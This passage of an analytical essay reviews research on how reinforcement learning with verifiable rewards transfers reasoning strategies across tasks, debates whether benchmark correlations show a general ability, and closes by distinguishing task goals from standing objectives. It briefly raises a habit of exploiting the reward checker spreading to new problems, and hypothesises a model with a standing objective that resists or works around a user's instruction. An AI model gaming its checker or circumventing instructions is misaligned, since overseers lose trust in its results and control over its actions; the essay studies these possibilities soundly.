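Reselection can explain why mathematics training improves programming even if the model gains no new general ability. It also explains why the same practice problems lowered Gemma's scores in science and planning but raised Qwen's, a difference that is hard to reconcile with the view that training builds a single problem-solving ability.

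But a general ability could still exist. It might have come from pre-training, in which case RLVR would mainly make it easier to see. Qwen's base model solved 90% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, so it already had much of the competence that appears in the trained model's Pass@1. If the ability did come from pre-training, the base model has it too, and anyone who argues that general ability brings standing objectives would have to explain why the base model lacks them or argue that it has them.

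The general ability might also be skill at choosing a strategy. A model that had become better at judging which method suits a problem would use fewer strategies per question, as Qwen did. In the two-stage model, by contrast, strategies become more or less likely according to what worked in training, whether or not a new problem needs them. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing the trained model on problems that need a strategy its training made less likely. A model that had learned to choose well would switch to that strategy, while one whose preferences had merely shifted would persist with the wrong one.

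The work on macros is the main complication for the interpretation that transfer comes from reusable strategies, because training may have produced some of the strategies that transfer. Such strategies would still not have aims of their own in the two-stage model, where the problem in the prompt determines which strategies are probable and nothing represents an aim that persists from one prompt to the next. But the formula would also apply to an undesirable habit. In practice, a strategy counts as valid if the checker rewards its answers, so a habit of exploiting the checker could become more probable in the same way as casework and spread to any new problem with enough overlap.

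## When a learned strategy carries over to new tasks and when it breaks down

A reasoning strategy is a surface strategy to the extent that it responds to a problem's presentation rather than its structure. The shallowest strategies are response formats and reactions to verbal cues, such as boxing one final answer or multiplying whenever a question contains "how many ways". Reusable procedures, such as solving equations, working backward from a result, or writing a program to do the arithmetic, go deeper. Selection rules go deeper still, because they pick a procedure according to the problem's structure, such as working backward when a question gives the result and asks for the input.

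These possibilities lead to different predictions about performance on an unfamiliar task. If a model has learned only a format and some cues, its score should rise where it used to lose marks for presentation, and fall again when someone rewords the question. If it has learned a procedure, it should improve on any task that the procedure suits, whatever the subject, but it may also apply the procedure where it doesn't fit. If it has learned a rule for choosing procedures, it should switch procedures when the structure of the problem changes, even on problems that look nothing like its training problems.

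### Format and cues in tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 legal positions, so a program can list them all and calculate the best moves. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to train three small instruct models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, to choose a move for a given position. Even when forced to answer in the exact format required, the untrained models found the best move only 0.4% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 27% to 76% for the trained models, so most of the gain did not come from learning the format.

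The trained models still relied on the wording of the prompt. The best model's accuracy was 73% when the prompt described the board in words and 44% when it drew the board in text characters. Replacing X and O with other symbols did less damage. On boards that were rotations or reflections of each other, the models chose corresponding moves only about 57% of the time, whether or not their training had included that group of boards. (Some boards have several equally good moves, so a mismatch isn't always a mistake.)

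Nagar and Tan then examined the hidden states with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into features that are easier to interpret. For each property of a board, they calculated an F-statistic, which is larger when boards that differ in that property are further apart in the model's representation. In a middle layer of the best model, the F-statistic for the stage of the game rose from 274 to 2,330 during training. It rose from 82 to 194 for the strategic situation, such as having to block, and fell from 26 to 12 for symmetry. They conclude that training made the model rely more on information already explicit in the prompt, without giving it new abstractions.

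The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. In another test, Nagar and Tan copied the hidden state at the answer position from one board into the model's processing of a second board. When they did this at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the first board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without copying. Copying at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect, so the model does not appear to compute its move from the middle-layer features that changed most. Nagar and Tan also took their measurements at the end of the prompt, before the chain of thought, and acknowledge that this would miss any reasoning the model builds up while writing. The drop on drawn boards is better evidence of a surface strategy than their hidden-state results.

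### Procedures that work outside their subject

The studies of transfer between domains mostly grouped problems by subject. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, tested whether the solution method matters more than subject. They used SFT on worked solutions, so their results are only indirect evidence about RLVR.

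A language model wrote 2,000 problems in four groups, crossing two topics (probability and combinatorics) with two methods. One method, invariant reasoning, looks for a quantity that stays the same while everything else changes. The other, double counting, counts the same collection in two ways and equates the totals. Each model was trained on 450 solutions from one group and tested on the others. For example, a model tested on probability problems that call for invariants might have trained on combinatorics problems with invariants (same method) or probability problems with double counting (same topic). Every group served as both same-method and same-topic training data, so the average difference between the two can't come from one group being better training data.

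A second set of 800 problems paired number theory and geometry with each of two other methods: counting the unwanted cases and subtracting them, and the pigeonhole principle (if there are more objects than boxes, some box must hold at least two). Goudarzi and colleagues trained five models on each set, with three random seeds per model. Training on problems that shared the test group's method beat training on problems that shared its topic in all 40 pairings of a model with a test group, by an average of 10.8 points in the first set and 14.3 in the second.

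The same-topic problems were closer in wording to the test problems, so similar wording can't explain why same-method practice helped more. Formatting probably doesn't explain it either, since both kinds of practice taught the model to present answers in much the same way. In Qwen3-4B, same-topic practice lowered scores on the first set by an average of 6.3 points, while same-method practice raised them by 9.9. Increasing the number of examples from 150 to 450 left the average gain from same-topic practice at about 2 points, while the gain from same-method practice grew from 9.7 to 13.3.

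However, Goudarzi and colleagues kept only problems that the language model solved by the intended method without being told to, whereas ordinary mathematics problems often mix methods. Some of the "methods" may also be recipes that go with a recognisable kind of question. In the second set, the advantage of same-method practice averaged 24.7 points on pigeonhole problems but only 3.7 on the others. A pigeonhole problem typically asks for the smallest number that guarantees something, and the answer is often a simple count plus one. Alternatively, pigeonhole problems may be better practice material, which would increase the advantage on pigeonhole tests and reduce it on the rest.

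For RLVR, some evidence comes from code interpreters, which let a model write and run a program while it reasons and use the output. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained Qwen2.5 models to use one on mathematics problems alone, then tested them on other subjects. The tests included GPQA, TheoremQA (questions that require applying a theorem) and WebInstruct, which covers subjects from physics to philosophy.

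| Test | 7B, no tool | 7B, tool, untrained | 7B, tool, trained | 32B, no tool | 32B, tool, untrained | 32B, tool, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32.4 | 28.5 | 35.6 | 38.6 | 35.1 | 46.4 |
| TheoremQA | 41.4 | 35.2 | 50.3 | 48.2 | 42.8 | 57.4 |
| WebInstruct | 60.4 | 52.3 | 73.6 | 68.5 | 61.9 | 82.3 |
| MATH500 | 51.9 | 18.0 | 86.0 | 43.1 | 37.0 | 93.8 |

Giving an untrained model the interpreter lowered its scores on every test in the table, and training on mathematics more than reversed the loss, including in other subjects. We would expect this if the model had learned a general procedure for using the tool. But the comparison lacks a model trained on the same problems without the tool, so some of the gain may come from mathematics training in general. Formatting probably also contributes, because half of the reward was for correctly formatted tool calls. The starting scores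 also look too low. Chen and colleagues describe their 7B baseline as the instruct model and report 51.9 on MATH500, whereas *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* gives 76.0 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

An example published by Chen and colleagues shows that a model can transfer the procedure of turning a question into an equation and running code without the knowledge needed to use it correctly. A chemistry question gives an equilibrium constant of 0.060 for the breakdown of nitrosyl chloride, along with starting pressures in torr, and asks for the final pressure of nitric oxide. The model's code uses the constant directly with pressures in torr and calculates that nitric oxide falls from 43 torr to about 37. Chemists normally define such constants for pressures in atmospheres, in which case the nitric oxide should rise.

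### Combining procedures

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, 2025) tested whether a model can learn to chain procedures it already has. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string, for example by reordering its characters, and gave them meaningless names like func_16 so that the model could not rely on pre-training. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct until it could apply a function from its name alone. Then they trained it with GRPO on problems such as func_2(func_16(x)) and tested it on functions that had not appeared in this stage.

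Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but the model stayed below 25% on chains of two functions and near zero on longer chains. After training on chains of two, it solved 64% of those, about 30% of chains of three (up from 5%) and 15% of chains of four (up from 1%). Rejection fine-tuning on the same problems reached only 15% on chains of two and never exceeded 2.6% on chains of three.

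Chaining therefore carried over to new functions and longer chains, but it weakened as the chains got longer. If the only errors were mistakes in applying individual functions, 64% accuracy on chains of two would imply 80% accuracy per function, and therefore about 51% on chains of three and 41% on chains of four. The actual scores on these longer chains were much lower.

The skill also transferred to Countdown, the number game. A model that had learned the basic Countdown operations and then trained on chains of string functions solved 35% of three-step Countdown problems, even though it had never practised combining steps in Countdown. The two tasks share almost no content, so this is good evidence that the model learned a reusable procedure. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained on Countdown itself also generalized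 only partly. The models handled more numbers than they had practised with, and new shapes of calculation, but kept struggling with calculations that nest to the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had practised two mathematical skills separately rarely solved problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues argue that this training did not reward combining skills, and later work supports them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but practising the skills separately does not reliably help with combined tasks. In *Composition-RL* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model scored 46.4% on three-part mathematics problems after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 73.7% when the training included two-part problems.

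Transfer also depends on the skills a model starts with. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that a small Llama model scored 36.9% on a zero-shot test when it learned the basic skills first and then combined them through reinforcement learning, compared with 10.5% when it learned directly from worked solutions to combined problems.

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, disagree about where this ability comes from. In their program-writing experiments, SFT taught models to combine operations as long as the worked examples allowed no shortcuts. Reinforcement learning preserved this ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations. The results may differ because the first stage used by Yuan and colleagues taught only single functions and left chaining to reinforcement learning.

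### Choosing a procedure

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, provide the most direct evidence that RLVR can teach a selection rule. They invented an arithmetic in which the numbers 0 to 10 have scrambled names and totals wrap around at 11. Some questions gave a starting number and asked for the result of several steps. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number. A model could work forward through the steps or backward from the result. Working forward suits the first kind of question, and working backward suits the second.

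The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on worked answers that used only forward working, only backward working, or a random mixture, then trained them with GRPO on longer problems. The forward-only copies levelled off at about 60% accuracy and the backward-only copies at about 50%. The copies that had learned both methods rose above 95% on both types of question, because they came to use the method that suited each question. This still happened when 90% of the practice problems asked for the result. About 90% of the answers then worked forward, and accuracy was nearly perfect, so the model had not simply come to prefer the most often rewarded method.

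Even so, the two types of question differ in wording ("What is the result?" versus "What is x?") as well as structure, so the wording alone would be enough to tell them apart. The test also included no new type of question.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge during reinforcement learning, which seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues. But part of the disagreement is about definitions, since Yuan and colleagues call chaining known functions a new skill, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues count it as an improvement to an existing strategy.

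### A model that abandons its better method

*Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, by Ziqi Pang and Yu-Xiong Wang, tests the selection rule on less familiar problems. Each prompt contains the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, together with an output, and the model has to find several different inputs that produce it. One function replaces each digit with its absolute difference from the next digit, comparing the last digit with the first. For the output 22, a model can reason that the two digits must differ by 2 and write down 20, 31 and 42, which Pang and Wang call derivation. It can also guess whole inputs and check them one by one, which they call enumeration. Either method can earn the reward.

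The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 200 GRPO steps on 18 many-to-one functions, in which several inputs can give the same output. Each training problem had an output of four to six digits and asked for two inputs. A language model labelled the method used in each answer, and its labels matched the researchers' in 96 of 100 answers they checked by hand. On six new functions with problems of the same size, the trained model used derivation in 85% of its answers and scored about 90%.

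The researchers then made the problems harder in four ways. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the only change was that the prompt asked for three to six inputs. The other three test sets used longer outputs (up to ten digits), longer outputs combined with more inputs, or functions whose outputs differ in length from their inputs. On these sets, the share of answers reached by derivation fell below half. Accuracy dropped to 6% on the length-changing functions. Most failures were enumerations that looped until the model ran out of tokens.

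The model gave up derivation, its better method, on many of the problems that most needed it. If it had learned derivation as a fixed procedure, it would have kept using it, perhaps with more errors. A sound rule for choosing between methods would also have led it to keep deriving, because each extra digit multiplies the number of possible inputs by ten and makes guessing less useful.

### Why practice on a different task helped

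The researchers then trained another copy on an equal mixture of the original problems and problems with one-to-one functions, where only one input gives each output. The added problems were less like the tests, which ask for several inputs. Yet over three runs, the average share of derivation on the length-changing functions rose from 48% to 93%, and accuracy rose from 5% to 22%. Adding more many-to-one functions didn't have this effect, so the variety of practice problems does not explain it.

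The researchers explain the result in terms of how much each step narrows the search. If there are |Y| possible answers and |Y*| correct ones, finding a correct answer requires

D = log₂(|Y| / |Y*|) bits of information

Suppose the input has five digits, so there are 100,000 possibilities. If 1,000 of them are correct, D is 6.6 bits, and a model that guesses at random needs about 100 guesses. If only one is correct, D is 16.6 bits, and guessing will almost never succeed within the limit of 8,192 tokens. Working out one digit from an equation supplies 3.3 bits by reducing ten possibilities to one, whereas ruling out one wrong guess among 100,000 supplies about 0.00001 bits. Guessing therefore earns some reward on many-to-one problems but hardly any on one-to-one problems, where nearly all the reward goes to derivation.

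They also show how a reward for the final answer alone can reinforce good intermediate steps. Let p be the probability that the model will eventually answer correctly, given what it has written so far. If a token raises p from 0.25 to 0.40, its contribution is 0.15. The contributions in an answer add up to its reward minus the initial p. GRPO doesn't credit tokens individually, but its average update over many answers is approximately proportional to what it would be if each token were credited with its own contribution. This makes the earlier point that pointless detours tend to cancel out more exact.

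The argument applies to anything that raises the chance of reward on the practice problems. It explains why training favours derivation on those problems, but not why the model stopped using derivation when the problems changed.

Two further experiments support this account. The model used derivation more often when the researchers cut the token limit to about 5,000 or added restrictions such as "the 1st digit cannot be 1, 3, 4, 7". However, the mixture that produced the most derivation, with three one-to-one problems for every many-to-one problem, was less accurate than the equal mixture. In a sample of harder problems, the 3:1 model made execution errors on 32.8%, compared with 24.2% for the equal mixture. The 3:1 model had less practice finding several answers, and it sometimes began a derivation correctly but gave a final answer before finishing.

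The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict from the hidden states which method an answer would use. For the model trained only on many-to-one problems, the classifier did better than chance before the model had written any reasoning. For the model trained on the mixture, it did so only after the part of the reasoning that analyses the function. They suggest that the first model may choose a method before it starts reasoning, while the second examines the problem first. This is plausible, but the prompt already contains the function's code, so an early choice could still depend on the problem.

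The researchers then gave both models ordinary mathematics tests, which neither had trained for:

| Test | Starting model | Equal mixture | Many-to-one only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 76.0 | 75.8 | 77.2 |
| Minerva | 36.0 | 37.5 | 34.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 47.5 | 62.5 | 55.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 37.6 | 39.9 | 38.1 |
| Average | 35.1 | 39.8 | 35.9 |

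Most of the mixture's 4.7-point gain in average score comes from three math competition exams, two from AIME and one from AMC 2023. Together these have 100 questions, and the trained model, answering each question once, got nine more right than the starting model did. A gain of nine questions is too small to show much transfer to mathematics.

The main experiments also use only one starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers chose it because it fell between two others they tried, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which reached only 27.1% on the basic task after training, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which reached 97.8% after 20 steps. A much stronger model might not abandon derivation in the same way.

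### Which degree of strategy the evidence supports

Format and cues account for part of many reported gains, but they can't explain why practice on the same method beat practice on the same topic, or why practice at chaining string functions helped with Countdown. Reusable procedures can explain both results. The evidence that models learn such procedures under RLVR comes mainly from controlled tasks with models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, since the larger code-interpreter study can't separate the effect of the tool from that of ordinary mathematics training.

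The evidence for a selection rule is more limited. RLVR can teach a model to match methods to the problem types in its training, but in the string-function model the match failed when the same kind of problem got longer. This fits the two-stage model, in which a language model falls back on the strategy it preferred before training when a problem overlaps little with its practice material.

The remedy also suggests that the rule a model learns for choosing a method depends on its practice problems. Adding one-to-one problems restored the better method without making the practice more like the test, so developers can widen the range of problems on which a model chooses well. But they would have to know which method they want and which problems reward it, and they can't tell from a score on familiar problems whether the choice will hold on new ones. In one pair of runs, the two models scored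 6% and 25% on length-changing functions but were almost equally accurate on the basic task, at 91% to 92%.

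## Whether broad gains show a single general ability

Commercial models are much larger than most of those in the experiments so far, train on a wider range of problems, and do well at law, medicine, programming and science. This breadth does not show that reinforcement learning has given them one unified problem-solving ability, because a model could do well on hundreds of tasks through hundreds of separately learned skills. The ability is unified only if the same mechanism produces the results in all these fields, so that improving it through practice in one field improves the others.

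### How closely benchmark scores move together

The main evidence for a single ability is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two programming tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If mathematics and programming were quite separate abilities, we would expect a bigger gap. However, some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of releases correlate highly because models released years apart rank similarly on almost any test.

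Other researchers have asked how many dimensions it takes to describe the scores. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models. If one sum captures nearly all of it, a single number per model can roughly predict that model's score on every test. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, ran this analysis on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate science. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used factor analysis, a related method, as did *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers the most varied tests.

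| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance captured by the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39, all from 2023 or later | About half |

In tests of people, the first dimension typically captures 40% to 60% of the variation in scores. Three of the four figures for language models are higher, and Epoch AI's falls within that range. Newer models being better at everything doesn't fully explain Krakauer's 90%, because the first dimension still captured 77% of the remaining variation after he subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark's scores.

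Ilić and Gignac nevertheless declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence, partly because the benchmarks resembled one another. They argue that a general ability should show up on spatial tests as well as verbal ones. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* also attributes its result partly to a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

Epoch AI also found signs of a weak second dimension. Models score high on it when they are relatively good at operating software and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models. The dimension's statistical significance is borderline, but Epoch AI notes that the pattern matches Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on programming agents.

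After Krakauer removed the first dimension, competition mathematics and graduate science were still positively correlated (0.59), as were school mathematics and programming (0.53), whereas school mathematics and graduate science were negatively correlated (−0.80). He takes the many negative correlations, which average −0.24, as a sign that the general factor hides specialized abilities. But that average is largely a product of the method. The first dimension weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so once it is removed, each model's five remainders add up to about zero. The remainders must then be negatively correlated on average, at −0.25 if they vary equally, so only the pattern of which benchmarks pair up is informative.

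Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first dimension captured 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among models released from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models arrived. The second group has only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a change. Three dimensions can always account for all the variance among four models, so the first would capture at least a third of it even if the scores were unrelated, and usually much more.

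### Reasoning models on a law-school admission test

Correlations among mathematics, science and programming tests are weak evidence about how models perform on tasks that involve no calculation, such as the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Test-takers find the flaw or missing assumption in an argument and answer questions about a passage, without needing any legal knowledge. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models the 77 multiple-choice questions from the April 2025 test. The developers say that the models' training data ends before that date, so none of them should have encountered the questions. Ku gave each model the questions separately, with a one-sentence request for the answer.

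Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered all 77 questions correctly. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 missed one question each, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed three, and QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, missed six. All of these models date from 2025. The perfect score needed some luck, since Kimi K2 Thinking got 97.2% on a larger set of 1,037 older questions, and a model with that accuracy would answer all 77 correctly about 11% of the time (0.972^77). But the five big models, all except QwQ-32B, are very good at this test, as each scored above 97% on the larger set.

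It is harder to say how much of this comes from reinforcement learning, because Ku did not test the models' base versions. GPT-4, an older model that did not write a long chain of thought before answering, had already scored 163 out of 180, better than 88% of test-takers. When Ku switched off the chain of thought in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, their accuracy fell by up to 8 points, mostly on the logical questions. Reasoning at length therefore helps with arguments in ordinary language, as it does with mathematics, but the models still answered about nine in ten questions correctly without it.

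Ku included two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's chains of thought. They wrote long reasoning in the same style but scored only 56% and 53%. In one question, an argument about paper money depended on the unstated assumption that playing cards were made of paper. R1 identified this assumption, while the 7-billion-parameter model considered whether playing cards were available and chose the wrong option. The two imitating models are about a hundredth of R1's size, so their lower scores could be due to their size, their training or both.

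The LSAT is also closer to the models' training than it looks. The organization that runs it publishes a past test each year, and companies have sold preparation material for decades, so the models may have trained on thousands of similar questions.

### Broad training as an alternative explanation

The developers of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini do not publish the mixture of tasks they use for reinforcement learning. The mixtures that other developers have described, such as DeepSeek's for R1 and the Allen Institute's for Olmo 3, are broad. When a model trained on an undisclosed mixture does well on law questions, an outsider can't tell whether it transferred a skill from mathematics or was trained on law.

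Cheng and colleagues trained Guru-7B on six domains, including logic puzzles, tables and programming. Someone who didn't know this might take its scores in those three domains as evidence that reinforcement learning had developed a general ability. But models from the same base that were trained mainly on mathematics stayed near zero on the zebra puzzles.

Broad training could also produce the correlations between benchmarks. Suppose mathematics and law share no skills, but developers improve their models at both with every release. If three-quarters of the variation in each benchmark's scores reflects how much a developer has invested overall, the two benchmarks will correlate at 0.75, about the median that Epoch AI found. Adjusting for release date, as Krakauer did, removes only part of this correlation, because developers often release a large and a small model at about the same time,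 and the large one usually does better on everything.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on superficially unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and developers work on each one separately because their customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI regards the Claude dimension as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' spending on specialized practice tasks for particular industries stronger evidence, although developers might spend that money even if each task also improved performance on the others.

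To test whether broad gains reflect a single general ability, Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained on and checking whether scores on it follow the general dimension. This is difficult because developers don't disclose their training mixtures, so outsiders don't know what would be unusual for a given model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly may also attract more attention than ones that fit the pattern, which would distort the sample of benchmarks.

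### Thomson's dice

Psychologists have argued about a similar inference for more than a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, contributed to performance in all of them. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) used dice to show that the pattern Spearman relied on could arise without a general ability.

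Thomson used dice to show that test scores can meet Spearman's criterion for a general factor when no general ability exists. If two totals use the same number of dice and share half of them, they correlate at 0.5 over many repetitions. Thomson built ten imaginary tests in this way. Each imaginary pupil received 145 dice, of which 109 counted towards one test only and 36 counted towards two to five tests each. No die counted towards more than half of the tests, so by construction there was no general ability. Thomson and his students threw 5,220 dice for a class of 36 pupils and applied Spearman's criterion to the scores. The result was 1.04, and a value close to 1 was supposed to prove that a general factor existed.

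Thomson later developed a version in which each test draws on small skills at random. Suppose that there are 1,000 skills, that each varies independently from one model to the next, and that a test score is the sum of the model's levels on the skills that the test uses. If two tests each use a random 500, they will have about 250 in common, and the correlation between their scores is

r = shared skills / √(skills used by the first × skills used by the second) = 250 / √(500 × 500) = 0.5

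More generally, if the tests use fractions p₁ and p₂ of the skills, the expected correlation is √(p₁ × p₂). The share of the variance that the first dimension captures follows from the correlations. For five tests that all correlate at r, it is (1 + 4r) / 5:

| Fraction of the skills each test uses | Correlation between tests | Variance captured by the first dimension (five tests) |
|---|---|---|
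| 25% | 0.25 | 40% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 60% |
| 75% | 0.75 | 80% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 92% |

When five tests each use half of the 1,000 skills, the first dimension captures as much variance as it does at the upper end of the range for people, even though only about 31 skills would contribute to all five tests.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that whenever a set of tests all correlate positively, they must have a leading factor to which every test contributes. He generated 1,000 sets of random positive correlations among five imaginary tests, and a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average. The existence of a general factor in language-model benchmarks is therefore uninformative, and only its strength needs explaining.

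For Thomson's model to produce the 90% that Krakauer found, each benchmark would have to use about 88% of the skills on which language models differ. Even the 77% that remained after he removed the time trend would require 71%. This is possible, because every benchmark requires a language model to understand the question, keep track of a long text and present an answer that the scorer can find. Formatting alone can change scores by tens of points. But that is a lot of overlap, and I suspect that differences in developers' overall investment account for part of the correlation.

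### The general-ability reply

Tredoux (2025), who defends Spearman, objects that Thomson assumed the general ability he claimed to remove. If a small skill can contribute to any test, Tredoux argues, it is already a piece of general ability, and Thomson has only divided that ability into parts. The mathematics partly supports this. In Spearman's theory, the correlation between two tests is the product of how strongly each depends on g, and Thomson's formula has the same form, with √p₁ and √p₂ as the two strengths. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, conclude that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

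The objection applies to the random-draw version but not to the dice of 1916, where no die counted towards more than five tests. Making the objection also means accepting that general ability can be just a large pool of small skills. If it is, training on mathematics improves the skills that mathematics uses, and performance elsewhere improves to the extent that other tasks use them. This is close to the view that transfer consists of reusable strategies.

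Tredoux's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that difficult problems have steps that depend on one another, so something has to find the relevant skills, put them in order and combine the partial results. Tredoux argues that any account of general intelligence has to include this process, which Thomson's model leaves out. In a language model, the counterpart would be a general rule for choosing and combining strategies, but there is little evidence for such a rule so far. The model that worked out string functions by derivation chose strategies well on problems like those it had practiced on, but it often resorted to guessing when the outputs got longer.

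Thomson wrote that the mathematics left open whether Spearman's general ability exists, and that it would be illogical to conclude that it is a fiction. Researchers who study language models are better placed to answer the question, because they can train one of two identical copies of a model in one domain and compare the copies in others, which Spearman could not do with pupils. These experiments find that gains cluster in some domains and miss others, which we would not expect if a single ability produced them.

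### Sutskever's doubts about reinforcement learning

Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI and head of Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025) that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He is puzzled that models do so well on hard tests while their economic effect lags far behind. He gives the example of a model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second.

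One of Sutskever's explanations concerns the choice of training tasks. Pre-training uses all the available text, but for reinforcement learning a company has to decide which tasks to build. He says he hears that every company has a team producing them, and he thinks researchers inadvertently take inspiration from the benchmarks they want to do well on at release. If he is right, rising scores on many benchmarks partly reflect the tasks developers chose for training.

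Sutskever compares the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agrees that the second student will probably have the better career, then asks what that student was doing before the 100 hours. Sutskever answers that the student has "it", but he does not explain what this missing ability is.

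Sutskever says that more pre-training made models better at everything, more or less uniformly, which suggests that whatever general ability they have comes mainly from that stage. This agrees with the finding that base models can already solve most of the problems that reinforcement learning makes them solve reliably. But he offers anecdotes and analogies instead of measurements, his company is pursuing a different approach, and he was speaking before the 2026 models appeared.

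He also judges generality by a different standard, how easily a system learns. People lack a great deal of knowledge but keep learning, so he compares a superintelligence to a brilliant 15-year-old who could quickly become a programmer or a doctor. Evolution might explain why people learn to see and walk so easily, but mathematics and programming are too recent for that, so he infers that people are better learners than models. Benchmark scores don't measure this kind of generality, because they show what a model can do after training, not how much training it needed. To test it, a researcher would have to choose a field new to the model and count how many practice problems it takes to reach a given score, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

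## The argument from general competence to lasting goals

People who disagree about whether a general problem solver would have lasting goals often mean different things by "goal". In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry contrasts the drives of evolved creatures, which stay the same in every context, with the narrow targets of digital systems, which depend on context. Training could also produce goals between these two kinds, and most of the evidence from cross-domain transfer concerns those.

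### Four things a model might have

A **task goal** is an aim that the prompt supplies and that ends with the task. A **disposition**, as before, is a habit that need not involve an aim. A **contextual preference** is an aim the model pursues in only one kind of setting, even if the prompt doesn't ask for it. A **standing objective** is an aim it pursues across unrelated settings.

The four come apart when the prompt changes the aim, leaves it open or conflicts with it:

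| | Prompt changes the aim | Prompt leaves the aim open | Prompt conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task goal | The model takes up the new aim | It follows the likeliest reading of the request | No conflict lasts, because the new instruction replaces the old aim |
| Disposition | The habit continues and serves the new aim | The habit appears by default | The habit weakens or stops, perhaps with lapses |
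| Contextual preference | The old aim interferes in its own setting only | The model pursues it in that setting only | The model resists in that setting and complies elsewhere |
| Standing objective | The old aim interferes everywhere | The model steers towards it everywhere | The model resists or finds a way around the instruction, if it can |

A model might learn in mathematics to check its answer by substituting it back into the equation. If a lawyer then gave it a long contract and asked for every clause that lets the supplier raise prices, it might list the clauses and compare each one with the contract's wording. Checking would have transferred from mathematics to law, but this is almost no evidence about the model's goals. The lawyer wanted an accurate list, so any of the four goals could be present.

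Now suppose a law lecturer asks the same model for a contract with five deliberate errors for students to find. If accuracy was only a task goal, the model plants the errors. If it has a disposition to check, it also checks that all five are there. If it prefers correct results only in mathematics, it plants the errors in the contract but repairs some of the steps when asked for a flawed proof. A standing objective of correctness would interfere with both tasks, for example by making the model flag the errors so that nobody could miss them.

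Next, the lawyer asks for a quick first impression, with no checking. A model with the habit might still compare a clause or two, then stop when reminded. A model with a standing objective would look for another way to check, such as running the comparison in a separate program. If the lawyer says only "have a look at this contract", the model with the habit might write a summary with carefully compared figures, while the model with the objective would look for mistakes in the contract and then in the next user's holiday plans.

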